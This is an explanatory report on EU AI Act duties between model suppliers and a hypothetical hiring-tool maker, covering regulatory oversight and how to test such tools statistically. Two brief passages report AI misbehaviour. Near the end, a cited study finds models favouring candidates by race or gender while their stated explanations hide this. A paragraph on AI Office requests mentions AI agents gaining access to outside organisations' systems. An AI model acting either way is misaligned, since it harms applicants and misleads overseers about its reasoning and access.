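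The firm might be in a stronger position if it had built its tool by giving a high-risk purpose to a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot product. It could then rely on paragraph 2, unless the supplier had ruled out such use. But the line between a model and a system is uncertain. Many suppliers sell access to a model through an interface that also filters inputs and outputs, and Sun and colleagues would count the interface as part of a system. Which paragraph the firm can invoke could depend on whether such a service counts as a model or a system.

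A supplier would normally rule out high-risk use in its usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Google's policy on generative AI contained a similar condition. Such a rule permits the hiring tool as long as a recruiter reviews the results, but the tool is still high-risk under the Act. A supplier would therefore struggle to present such a policy as a clear exclusion of high-risk systems.

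### Fines and a gap in the timetable

Breaching either paragraph can now lead to a fine under Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for small mid-caps too, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine would be €300 million for a supplier with a turnover of €10 billion, and €60,000 for a hiring firm with a turnover of €2 million.

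Paragraph 4 requires both companies to make the agreement, so the firm also risks breaching it if the supplier ignores its emails. A sensible authority would ask who had refused, so the firm should keep its requests and any replies. More likely, the supplier will offer every customer the same short text, which declares that its existing documentation is all the necessary information. That would be a written agreement, but whether it is lawful depends on whether the documentation enables the firm to comply fully, and no court or authority has yet had to decide this.

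The firm also cannot take such a dispute to the Commission's complaints channel, which covers only the rules for models in Articles 53 to 55.

Article 25 is also of little use while the firm is preparing its first risk assessment. For hiring tools, it applies only from December 2027, along with the other duties for high-risk systems. To start selling in January 2028, the firm has to choose a model, test the tool and write most of its file during 2027. For nearly all of that year, the supplier owes it only what Article 53 requires. The firm would do well to put its demands into the contract when it chooses the model, while it can still choose another supplier.

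The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, which also covers cloud computing, contains contract terms for other purposes. The Commission also plans guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until those guidelines are published, each firm has to work out for itself what it may reasonably ask for.

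### What a written agreement could contain

The most detailed proposals come from Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote it in June, shortly before the EU adopted the amended text. He goes through the duties of a system provider and lists what a supplier might disclose for each. The following are the items that matter most for the hiring tool:

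| The firm's duty | What the supplier could disclose |
|---|---|
| Managing risks (Article 9) | Risks it has identified, measures it has taken, the scope of its tests |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Contents of the data, known gaps, results of bias assessments where available |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies between uses and over time, what makes it worse |
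| Keeping logs (Article 12) | Whether the supplier records the model's operation, and access to relevant logs |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Updates, newly found risks and weaknesses |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents with the same model in other companies' systems |

An agreement along these lines would give the firm much more information than Annex XII does. If the supplier disclosed that the model misreads tables in long documents, for instance, the firm could test that weakness first. Suppose the firm can test 1,000 CVs and has thought of 20 possible weaknesses, so it can use 50 CVs for each. If one weakness causes errors in 2% of the affected CVs, a test with 50 has a 36% chance of finding no errors. If the supplier's information narrows the list to four that include this weakness, the firm can use 250 CVs for each, and the chance of finding no errors falls below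 1%.

Schnurr would require a supplier to answer a firm's request only if the information is necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the firm might have to substantiate its request. Otherwise, he argues, suppliers with many customers would receive too many speculative questions, which would delay their answers to urgent ones. He suggests judging requests by how much the component influences the risks of the finished system. The model in the hiring tool produces the score itself, so the firm would have a strong claim to detailed information about it. The firm would be entitled to far less information about a web service that the tool calls only to check the spelling of a university's name.

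He also proposes that firms request information through their existing contracts. Many firms rent a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the company that trained it. Such a firm would ask the cloud company, which would then ask the model supplier. This would spare a small firm from tracking down every company whose software affects its product, including services that an AI agent may call only while it is running. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives little detail on what companies further up the chain owe each other. If the cloud company failed to secure the information in its own contract, it could be willing to help but know no more than the firm does.

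The duties would also apply only to a supplier that has a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system, and that supplier could avoid them by excluding high-risk use in its terms. It would lose that protection if its conduct showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it, for example if it advertised its model for hiring. Paragraph 2 contains a similar exclusion, but the EU did not add one to paragraph 4 when it amended the article a month later. A supplier that relies on the exclusion is therefore relying on an interpretation of the law.

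CERRE says that the series received "support and/or input" from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and that the views are the author's alone. Microsoft sells access to AI models and so stands to gain from narrow duties on suppliers, which is a reason to look closely at the two limits. The case for passing information along existing contracts is strong whoever paid for the work, because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a company it does not know exists.

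### Trade secrets

Suppliers have serious reasons to withhold some of this information. Competitors can gain a great deal from knowing which training data a supplier used and in what mixture, and attackers could exploit a list of security weaknesses. The Act's Recital 88, which explains the purpose of Article 25, says that cooperation should not compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. Schnurr adds that suppliers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive. Confidentiality agreements help protect information shared with ten customers, but they are unlikely to keep it secret among ten thousand.

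However, much of what the hiring firm needs would not help anyone copy the model. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from knowing that it underrates foreign degrees or is due for an update in March. IBM's score on the transparency index also shows that at least one commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although its business customers may value openness more than other companies' customers do. The trade-secret argument is strongest for training data, source code and unrepaired security flaws, and weakest for error rates, known failure modes and notice of updates. A supplier that refuses to disclose any of these last three should have to give a reason for each.

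For the most sensitive items, Schnurr suggests that the supplier could inform a public authority or a trusted private third party instead of the system provider. Article 25(4) does not currently provide for this, because the supplier must give the information to the provider. Schnurr thinks the supplier and provider could arrange disclosure to a private third party by contract, while disclosure to a public authority would need guidance from regulators. Either option would let someone competent examine the supplier's evidence, but the provider would learn less. It might learn that an expert considered the supplier's bias tests adequate, but not where the model performs worst, which it needs to know to design its own tests and safeguards.

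Punzi and colleagues are less confident that the existing rules will produce enough evidence. After building their toolkit for recruitment systems, they compared the information needed to answer its questions with what the AI Act and the Code of Practice make available, to identify the "residual informational deficits" that come with using another company's model. They warn that these gaps may prevent a provider from collecting the evidence it needs to show compliance. An employer that cannot find out how the tool works will also struggle to oversee it, and a rejected applicant who asks the employer for an explanation will get a poor one.

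Their analysis covers what the rules provide for, so it cannot show how much individual suppliers share in practice. It also predates any experience with the amended Article 25. But the comparison of the two annexes supports their concern, since system providers have no automatic right to the supplier's bias checks or evaluation results. Schnurr's proposals could close part of the gap if suppliers accepted them, but the firm still couldn't confirm that the supplier's information is complete.

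### What open weights reveal

The firm could avoid some of these problems by choosing a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, and running it on its own computers. The supplier could not then change the model without the firm's knowledge, which would settle the question about updates, one of the firm's four. The firm could also keep complete logs and hold sensitive test data on its premises. It could examine the model's internal activity while the model scores a CV, and look for signs that a career gap lowers the score.

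The weights do not contain a list of the supplier's training documents, the results of its unpublished tests, or a record of which answers its human raters preferred. Punzi and colleagues point out that even open-source models remain partly opaque, because a large model consists of billions of numbers. A firm with three engineers may learn no more from the weights than it would through an interface. Punzi and colleagues also note that companies often prefer closed models because these have performed better in benchmark comparisons, so choosing an open model can mean accepting lower accuracy.

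The law can even leave the user of an open model with less documentation. Article 53 exempts suppliers of free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk, though they must still publish the summary of training content. Article 25(4) does not exempt them, so on its wording the hiring firm and the developer of a free model would need a written agreement. It is unclear how this could work for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. On Schnurr's reading there would be no duty, because a download alone does not create a contract about a high-risk system. The firm would then have full access to the model, but the developer would not have to answer its questions.

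## Who checks the assessment, and what can they demand to see?

The hiring firm carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Nobody outside the firm has to read its risk assessment before the tool goes on sale, and officials see the file only if they ask for it later.

### Checks before sale

*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) distinguishes internal assessments, under Annex VI of the Act, from third-party assessments, under Annex VII. Article 43 prescribes internal assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The firm checks that its quality management system meets the Act and compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It also confirms that the tool's development and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration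 of conformity and registers the tool in an EU database. So the people who chose to test only the names on CVs also decide whether that test was good enough.

According to Recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and hiring or credit software poses different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas later.

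An outside assessor, called a notified body, may have to assess two groups of systems. The first is biometric systems, whose providers may use the internal procedure only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so for now such a provider would need a notified body. The second is AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which follows the procedure in the product's own law. That procedure usually involves a notified body, and the amended Article 43 makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment. If the product's law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or EU specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

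A company might sell software that suggests diagnoses and runs on another company's language model. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body may examine. The body reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its relevant parameters, subject to trade secret law.

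The software company cannot hand over parameters it never had, and Annex VII places no duty on the model supplier. But the notified body can refuse the certificate the company needs to sell its product, so the company has a strong reason to secure technical access in its written agreement with the supplier. Annex VII also requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again if the training data fall short of the requirements. A company that rents its model cannot do this, so it would have to switch models or persuade the supplier to retrain.

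The July 2026 amendment also added Annex XIV, a list of codes for the types of AI system that an organisation can seek designation to assess as a notified body. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. An assessor designated only for image-recognition software therefore cannot certify the diagnosis software. Many existing assessors of medical devices and other products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The new code should make the assessors more competent, but it gives them no additional access to the model. Annex XIV has no entry for employment, because no notified body assesses hiring tools.

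### What a national authority can demand

Once the tool is on sale, the national market surveillance authority can investigate it. Most of its powers come from a general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. The authority can demand technical documents and information about the supply chain, inspect business premises unannounced, acquire products under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them (EUR-Lex, 2024). For example, an official could open an account for an invented employer and upload CVs. The authority must use these powers in proportion to the possible harm, and some countries may require a court's approval first.

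Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* also requires providers to give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used to develop a high-risk system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The hiring firm can supply its test CVs and results but not the model's training data, whether or not those data count as "used for the development" of the tool.

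Paragraph 13 lets the authority see the system's source code under two conditions. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and it must have either exhausted testing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. The tool's source code is the program that assembles the prompt, calls the model and sorts the scores. Reading it could reveal that the tool subtracts points for a missing employment date, but not why the model gives a nurse with a foreign degree 61 points instead of 74.

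Article 74 does not mention the model's parameters. Annex VII lists trained models and parameters separately from source code, which counts against reading "source code" in Article 74 to include them. As written, the rules therefore give a notified body more access to the model inside a medical device than a state authority has to the model inside a hiring tool.

A firm that gives the authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a separate fine. For a small company the limit is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a hiring firm with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €20,000. The firm is likely to worry more about the authority's power to take the tool off the market.

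### When a provider denies that its system is high-risk

A firm might try to avoid all of this by claiming an exemption, for example by renaming its product a "CV summariser" even though it still sorts the summaries by score. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the Annex III areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

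An authority with sufficient reason to doubt such a claim must evaluate the system against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 80*. If the authority finds the system high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance without undue delay. The European Commission's *Article 80* adds that a provider who fails to do so faces fines and provisional measures, which can include a ban on sales. The sorted summaries would probably decide the case against the firm, since a system that evaluates individual applicants from their personal data is profiling them.

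A provider that relies on the exemption must still register its system in the EU database and state which condition it invokes. However, the July 2026 amendment removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the entry. An official browsing the database can see that the provider of a "CV summariser" says the tool does only preparatory work, but she has to ask the firm why. If she does not ask, the claim may go unchecked, even though the firm may never have written the risk assessment that Article 9 would require without the exemption.

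### A stalled investigation

Suppose a nurse complains in spring 2028 that the hiring tool ignored her Romanian diploma. An official opens an investigation on 3 April and asks the firm for its file. It arrives three weeks later with the test CVs, the supplier's standard documentation and the firm's correspondence with the supplier.

According to the file, the tool misreads 0.7% of CVs with foreign qualifications or other unusual features. The firm took its test CVs from a collection that researchers had posted online. If the model had seen that collection in training, the true error rate could be several times higher. To judge whether the estimate is sound, the official wants three facts about the model:

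- whether its training data included the collection
- what the supplier's own evaluations found about foreign qualifications
- whether the supplier changed the model after the firm's test

The firm has already asked the supplier for information and received no useful reply, so the official writes to the supplier herself on 2 May. It is unclear whether she can compel an answer. The AI Act extends the general powers over "economic operators" to all operators within its scope, including companies that place general-purpose models on the market. She could therefore argue that her power to demand technical information about a product covers the supplier. The supplier could reply that only the Commission supervises models. The supplier must keep the fuller documentation described in Annex XI ready for national authorities, but under the Code of Practice, signatories release it only when the AI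 Office asks, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. On 23 May the supplier refers her to the AI Office.

On 1 June she sends the AI Office a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 75* allows this in paragraph 3 when an authority cannot conclude an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The Office must reply without delay and within 30 days, which means by 1 July. By then the investigation will have lasted 89 days, and a client with 10,000 applicants a year will have put about 2,400 more people through the tool.

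Before the Office helps, the official must have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information. Article 75 doesn't define this phrase, but it applies the procedure of Regulation 2019/1020, which expects an authority to try "all reasonable possible investigations" first. The Office could send her request back because she should have tested the tool with newly written CVs. That would be a fair objection to her question about the collection, since new CVs could reveal a higher error rate regardless of what the model saw in training. But she cannot learn what the supplier found in its own evaluations by running tests. A sensible standard would require her to write to both companies, set deadlines, and run any affordable test that could substitute for the missing information, but not to take the supplier to court.

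The Office also decides what she receives. It must supply the information it "considers to be relevant" to whether the tool breaks the law, although it has not investigated the tool and may know little about hiring. If she asks for "all information on bias" and gets a short reply, she cannot tell whether little exists or the Office left something out. She could tell if she sent numbered questions, each with a sentence on how the answer would affect her conclusion.

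Under the general procedure, an authority can refuse a request from its counterpart in another country if the counterpart has not shown that the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. Article 75 applies this procedure "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), so the AI Office could probably refuse on either ground. The second ground would become important if authorities in many countries sent requests at once.

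### Information the AI Office does not have

The Office might answer the question about model changes from documentation it already holds. It would probably have to ask the supplier whether the training data included a particular collection of CVs, because even the documentation meant for authorities describes the data only in general terms.

The general procedure supports the official, because it requires the requested authority to investigate to get information it lacks. But the Office's power to ask suppliers has a narrower purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation a supplier keeps under the model rules, and any additional information needed to assess that supplier's compliance with the Act. The official is assessing the hiring firm's compliance, so a supplier's lawyer could object that the question about the CVs falls outside Article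 91.

This objection has good answers. Article 75(3) provides that access to the information "shall be enforced", which would mean little if the Office could only forward what it already had. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88* also lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over suppliers where their own tasks make this necessary and proportionate. The supplier's compliance may also be in question, because it has to tell system providers enough to understand the model's limitations, and since July 2026 it can be fined over the written agreement it owes the hiring firm. If the Office asks whether the supplier knew that its model misread foreign diplomas, the answer is relevant to both duties.

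The wider reading is therefore better, and signatories of the Code of Practice have in any case promised to answer requests under Article 75(3). But no court has ruled on the question, and a supplier that contests a request could delay its answer well beyond 30 days. Even without a dispute, if the Office spends a week on the official's request and gives the supplier three weeks to respond, it has only two of the 30 days left to check the answer.

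The Office has less power to examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model through an interface, source code or other technical means, and to appoint independent experts. It may evaluate a model only to assess the supplier's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Misreading Romanian diplomas is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so the Office could not evaluate the model just because a national official wants to know how it handles CVs.

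Some information will not exist. If the supplier never tested its model on foreign qualifications, the Office can only report that fact. This still helps the official, because she then knows that the only evidence is the firm's own test, which may be contaminated.

If the supplier does have damaging results, the official may still have difficulty using them, because she must keep confidential what the Office sends her. Yet any order against the firm must state its exact grounds, and except in urgent cases the firm has at least ten working days to comment beforehand. She may have to describe the weakness in general terms, without the supplier's figures, and the firm may complain that it cannot defend itself against evidence it has not seen.

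If the Office sends nothing useful, the official can still act. Article 21 of the Act requires the firm to give her everything needed to show that the tool complies, if she makes a reasoned request. A test on CVs that the model may already have seen is weak evidence of compliance. She could find the risk assessment inadequate without proving that the tool is unsafe, and order the firm to repeat the test with new CVs within a month. If she had serious doubts, she could restrict sales in the meantime. She should keep such orders proportionate, since the firm asked its supplier for the facts and was refused.

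### One company or two

The investigation would have been simpler if the model supplier had built the hiring tool itself, because the AI Office would then have been the sole supervisor of both. The original Act already gave the Office powers over systems whose provider also made the model. The July 2026 amendment made those powers exclusive for most such systems and extended them to systems built by another company in the same group. It also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

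| System | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring firm's tool, on another company's model | National authority | Two unrelated companies |
| A hiring tool made by the model supplier or its subsidiary | AI Office | Same company or group |
| A hiring tool built into LinkedIn | AI Office | The EU has designated LinkedIn as a very large platform |
| A credit scorer that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor | Exception for financial institutions |
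| Medical software from the model supplier | National authority | Exception for products under Annex I |
| Software from the model supplier for running a power grid | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |

The Office also does not supervise systems provided by law enforcement or border authorities, systems for the administration of justice, or most deployers. If an employer uses a hiring tool from the model's supplier, the Office supervises the supplier and a national authority supervises the employer, so one complaint about a rejected application may involve both.

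Articles 75a to 75d, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, give the Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems in its remit. It can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them, and preserve data. It can request information informally or by a binding decision. A company that ignores a binding decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. A company can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Office can make binding. Before a decision, the company receives the Office's preliminary findings and can see much of the case file. The Office must publish its final decisions.

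The Office lacks this direct power to order access and explanations for systems outside its remit. If the model's supplier also sold the hiring tool, the Office could order it to explain how the tool handles foreign diplomas, without first suspecting a breach of the rules for models. If an independent firm sells an identical tool built on the same model, the national official has to go through the AI Office, which has to fit the question within Article 91. The amendment therefore improves supervision most where one company holds all the information, and changes little in the harder case where two companies are involved.

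### The case for and against centralising

The amendment's recitals justify the change on grounds of coherence, effectiveness and the reach of the systems concerned. The Commission already supervises the models, so the same experts can trace a fault from a model into a product. A supplier that sells one tool in 27 countries deals with one supervisor and cannot receive conflicting orders. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) reports that researchers worry that largely national supervision may lead to uneven enforcement. By March 2026 the Commission's list named contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for designating them.

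A central office is also further from the people affected. Judging a hiring tool requires knowledge of local qualifications, languages and labour law, which a national authority is more likely to have or to find nearby. The exceptions for banks, medical products and power grids reflect this reasoning, and it is not obvious why the same reasoning should matter less for employment. The Act calls for national authorities to be independent and impartial, while the Commission, which runs the AI Office, also sets AI policy and wants to promote the industry. If the Office lacks staff or hesitates to act against a large supplier, a national authority cannot take over the case. It can only send a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

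Resources are the weak point of central oversight. Under the amendment, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's budget procedure will determine the amount. On balance, the change makes sense where one company makes both the model and the system, provided the Office gets enough specialists. Where different companies make them, joint investigations would help more than changing the division of responsibility again. Article 74 already lets national authorities and the Commission investigate together, with the Office coordinating, but only for categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. One nurse's complaint would not qualify until similar cases appeared in another country.

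### Access for equality bodies

The nurse might have complained to an equality body, a public institution that deals with discrimination, instead of the market surveillance authority. Article 77 gives such bodies access to information about AI systems when they need it to carry out their mandate. Before the July 2026 amendment, they had their own right to documentation kept under the Act. Now they request it from the market surveillance authority. The authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

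The new route saves the firm from answering several authorities separately and gives the equality body a partner with technical powers. The route covers any information created or maintained under the Act, as well as formal documentation, and the two authorities must help each other. The amendment kept the equality body's right to ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system if it is unclear from the documents whether discrimination occurred.

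The drawback is that an equality body now depends on another authority's speed and interest. Article 77 sets no deadline in days, so a discrimination case could be delayed where the market surveillance authority has few staff. The amendment's recitals confirm, however, that equality bodies keep any power under other laws to question companies directly. Losing the AI Act's direct route will therefore matter mainly to equality bodies without strong national powers. It is also uncertain whether an equality body could see information about the model that the AI Office had supplied in confidence.

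### Powers used so far

The duties for high-risk hiring tools begin in December 2027, so no authority can yet have investigated whether such a tool complies. No request under Article 75(3) appears to have become public. The procedural rules for the AI Office's new cases against system providers are unfinished. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (19 November 2026) supports the draft's rules on access to case files but calls for better protection of third parties that give the Commission information. A small firm that reports on its model supplier would have good reason to want that protection.

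The Office has begun to use its powers over model suppliers. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had not published a summary of their training content. The Office still prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with suppliers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used when dialogue is not enough.

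The best-known requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the Office acted after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the use of models is monitored. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

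These cases show that the Office will make formal demands of the largest suppliers when voluntary answers are inadequate. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat the nurse's case, because they concern serious incidents and the suppliers' own duties. The same specialists would have to divide their time between such cases and a request about foreign diplomas in one country's hiring market.

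## Can testing the finished system make up for missing knowledge of the model?

The official investigating the nurse's complaint could not find out what the model had seen in training, but she could still test the hiring tool. In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs to a system and examines the outputs without seeing its inner workings. She would upload CVs and a job description, then record the scores and the ranking. This requires no help from the model supplier, and it tests the whole product together, from the prompt and the software that extracts text from a CV to the model and the sorting rule. Such tests can measure common errors and large differences between groups well, but they are much worse at detecting rare failures and often leave the cause of an error unclear.

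### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the firm wants to claim that its tool misreads fewer than one CV in 1,000. It tests *n* CVs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, each CV has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing. If the results are independent of each other, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of *p* for which

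(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the firm tests about 3,000 CVs and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Even that claim allows many errors when the firm has 50 clients with 10,000 applicants each:

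| CVs tested without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Misread CVs a year this allows, among 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

A single error raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would then need about 4,700 CVs to support the same claim. If it corrects the prompt after an error, it needs new CVs for the next test. Rerunning the original 3,000 until none fails would not count as a clean run, because the firm has adjusted the tool to those CVs.

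Sending 3,000 CVs to a language model costs little, but checking the results is expensive. If a person needs five minutes per CV to compare the extracted facts with the original, the test takes 250 hours of work. A small firm can afford that once, but probably not every month.

### How many applicants does a bias test need?

A misread diploma is visible in a single CV, but bias usually appears only when the tester compares groups. Suppose a client invites 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. The firm wants a test that would detect this gap. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of applicants it needs in each group is approximately

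*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two invitation rates vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the gap. The result is 1,443, and a slightly more exact formula gives 1,447, so the firm needs about 1,450 men and 1,450 women. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps require much larger samples. Distinguishing 20% from 18% takes about 6,000 people per group.

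A test with 200 people per group would have about an 18% chance of detecting the original gap. The firm could truthfully report that it "found no significant difference" even though the test was unlikely to find one. The official should therefore ask which gaps the test can rule out. If 18% of the people in each group received an invitation, the data would still be compatible with a gap of up to about 7.5 percentage points in either direction.

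The firm can test far fewer CVs if it uses pairs that differ in only one attribute, such as gender. When it compares real applicants, the men and women may differ in qualifications by chance, and the test must be large enough for these differences to average out. Both CVs in a pair have the same qualifications. Suppose the tool invites only the man in 5% of pairs and only the woman in 1%, which again makes a gap of four points. The firm could detect this gap with the same power using about 290 pairs, or 580 CVs instead of 2,900. If the model's scores fluctuate, the results will differ by chance in more pairs. If the figures rose to 7% and 3%, the firm would need about 490 pairs.

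Like the firm's name test, pairs show only the effect of the attribute that the tester changes. Some attributes also have no exact counterpart. To test for bias against foreign nurses, for example, someone must first decide which German qualification is equivalent to a particular Romanian diploma. A thorough firm would use both pairs, which help to isolate a cause, and records of real applicants, which show the combined effect of everything in a CV.

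### When the calculations stop holding

These calculations assume that the results are independent. A firm that cannot find 3,000 CVs might take 30 and have a language model write 100 variants of each. If the tool reads all variants of a CV correctly or none of them, the firm has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit on the tool's error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, scoring the same CV many times shows how much its score fluctuates, but not how well the tool reads other CVs.

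The test CVs must also resemble those the tool will receive. Suppose unusual CVs make up 20% of real applications but only 2% of the test collection, or 60 out of 3,000. If the tool misreads 2% of unusual CVs and no others, the firm has a 30% chance of seeing no errors. It would then claim an error rate below 0.1% when the real rate was 0.4%. To avoid this, the firm can decide in advance how many CVs to test from each important group, and report a separate upper limit on the error rate for each.

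Testing also depends on recognising the errors. Many firms use another language model to mark the results because human checking is slow. If that model detects only 80% of errors, 3,000 results with no detected errors support an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000. The firm can estimate the detection rate by having people check a sample of the marks, including those for CVs that the model passed.

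Finally, the limit holds only until the supplier updates the model. The firm can control the other assumptions through careful design, but if it rents the model, it cannot control when the supplier makes updates.

### Adding the people who use the system

A supplier may offer its own test results in place of the firm's. Their usefulness depends on how well results for a model carry over to a product that people use. The clearest experiment on this concerns medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name relevant medical conditions and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had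 listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group searched the web or went to health sites they trusted. Each group gave 600 responses. Given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

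Users often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many users left it out of their answer. A tester who examined only the models would have missed both the omitted symptoms and the unused suggestions.

Two cheaper kinds of test also failed to predict the results. The models did well on medical licensing exam questions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

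The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The hiring tool also differs from a medical chatbot because it receives a complete CV and does not have to ask anyone for information. But a recruiter still has to act on its output, and the firm has never tested whether recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. It could plant 100 wrongly low scores in realistic lists and give these to recruiters. If they notice ten, the firm can lower its estimate of uncorrected errors by about a tenth. The results for medical advice suggest that the firm should run this test with real recruiters rather than a language model imitating them.

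### Bias that appears only in realistic conditions

A hiring experiment shows that the text around a CV can matter as much as the CV itself. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates. They used real CVs from information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

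In a simple version of the test, which followed earlier studies, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. When bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, which is still discrimination against the candidates who lose interviews because of it.

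The effects were hard to predict. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when the researchers also asked for the top 10%. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An official should therefore not treat the hiring tool as fair just because the short justifications it prints beside each score don't mention them.

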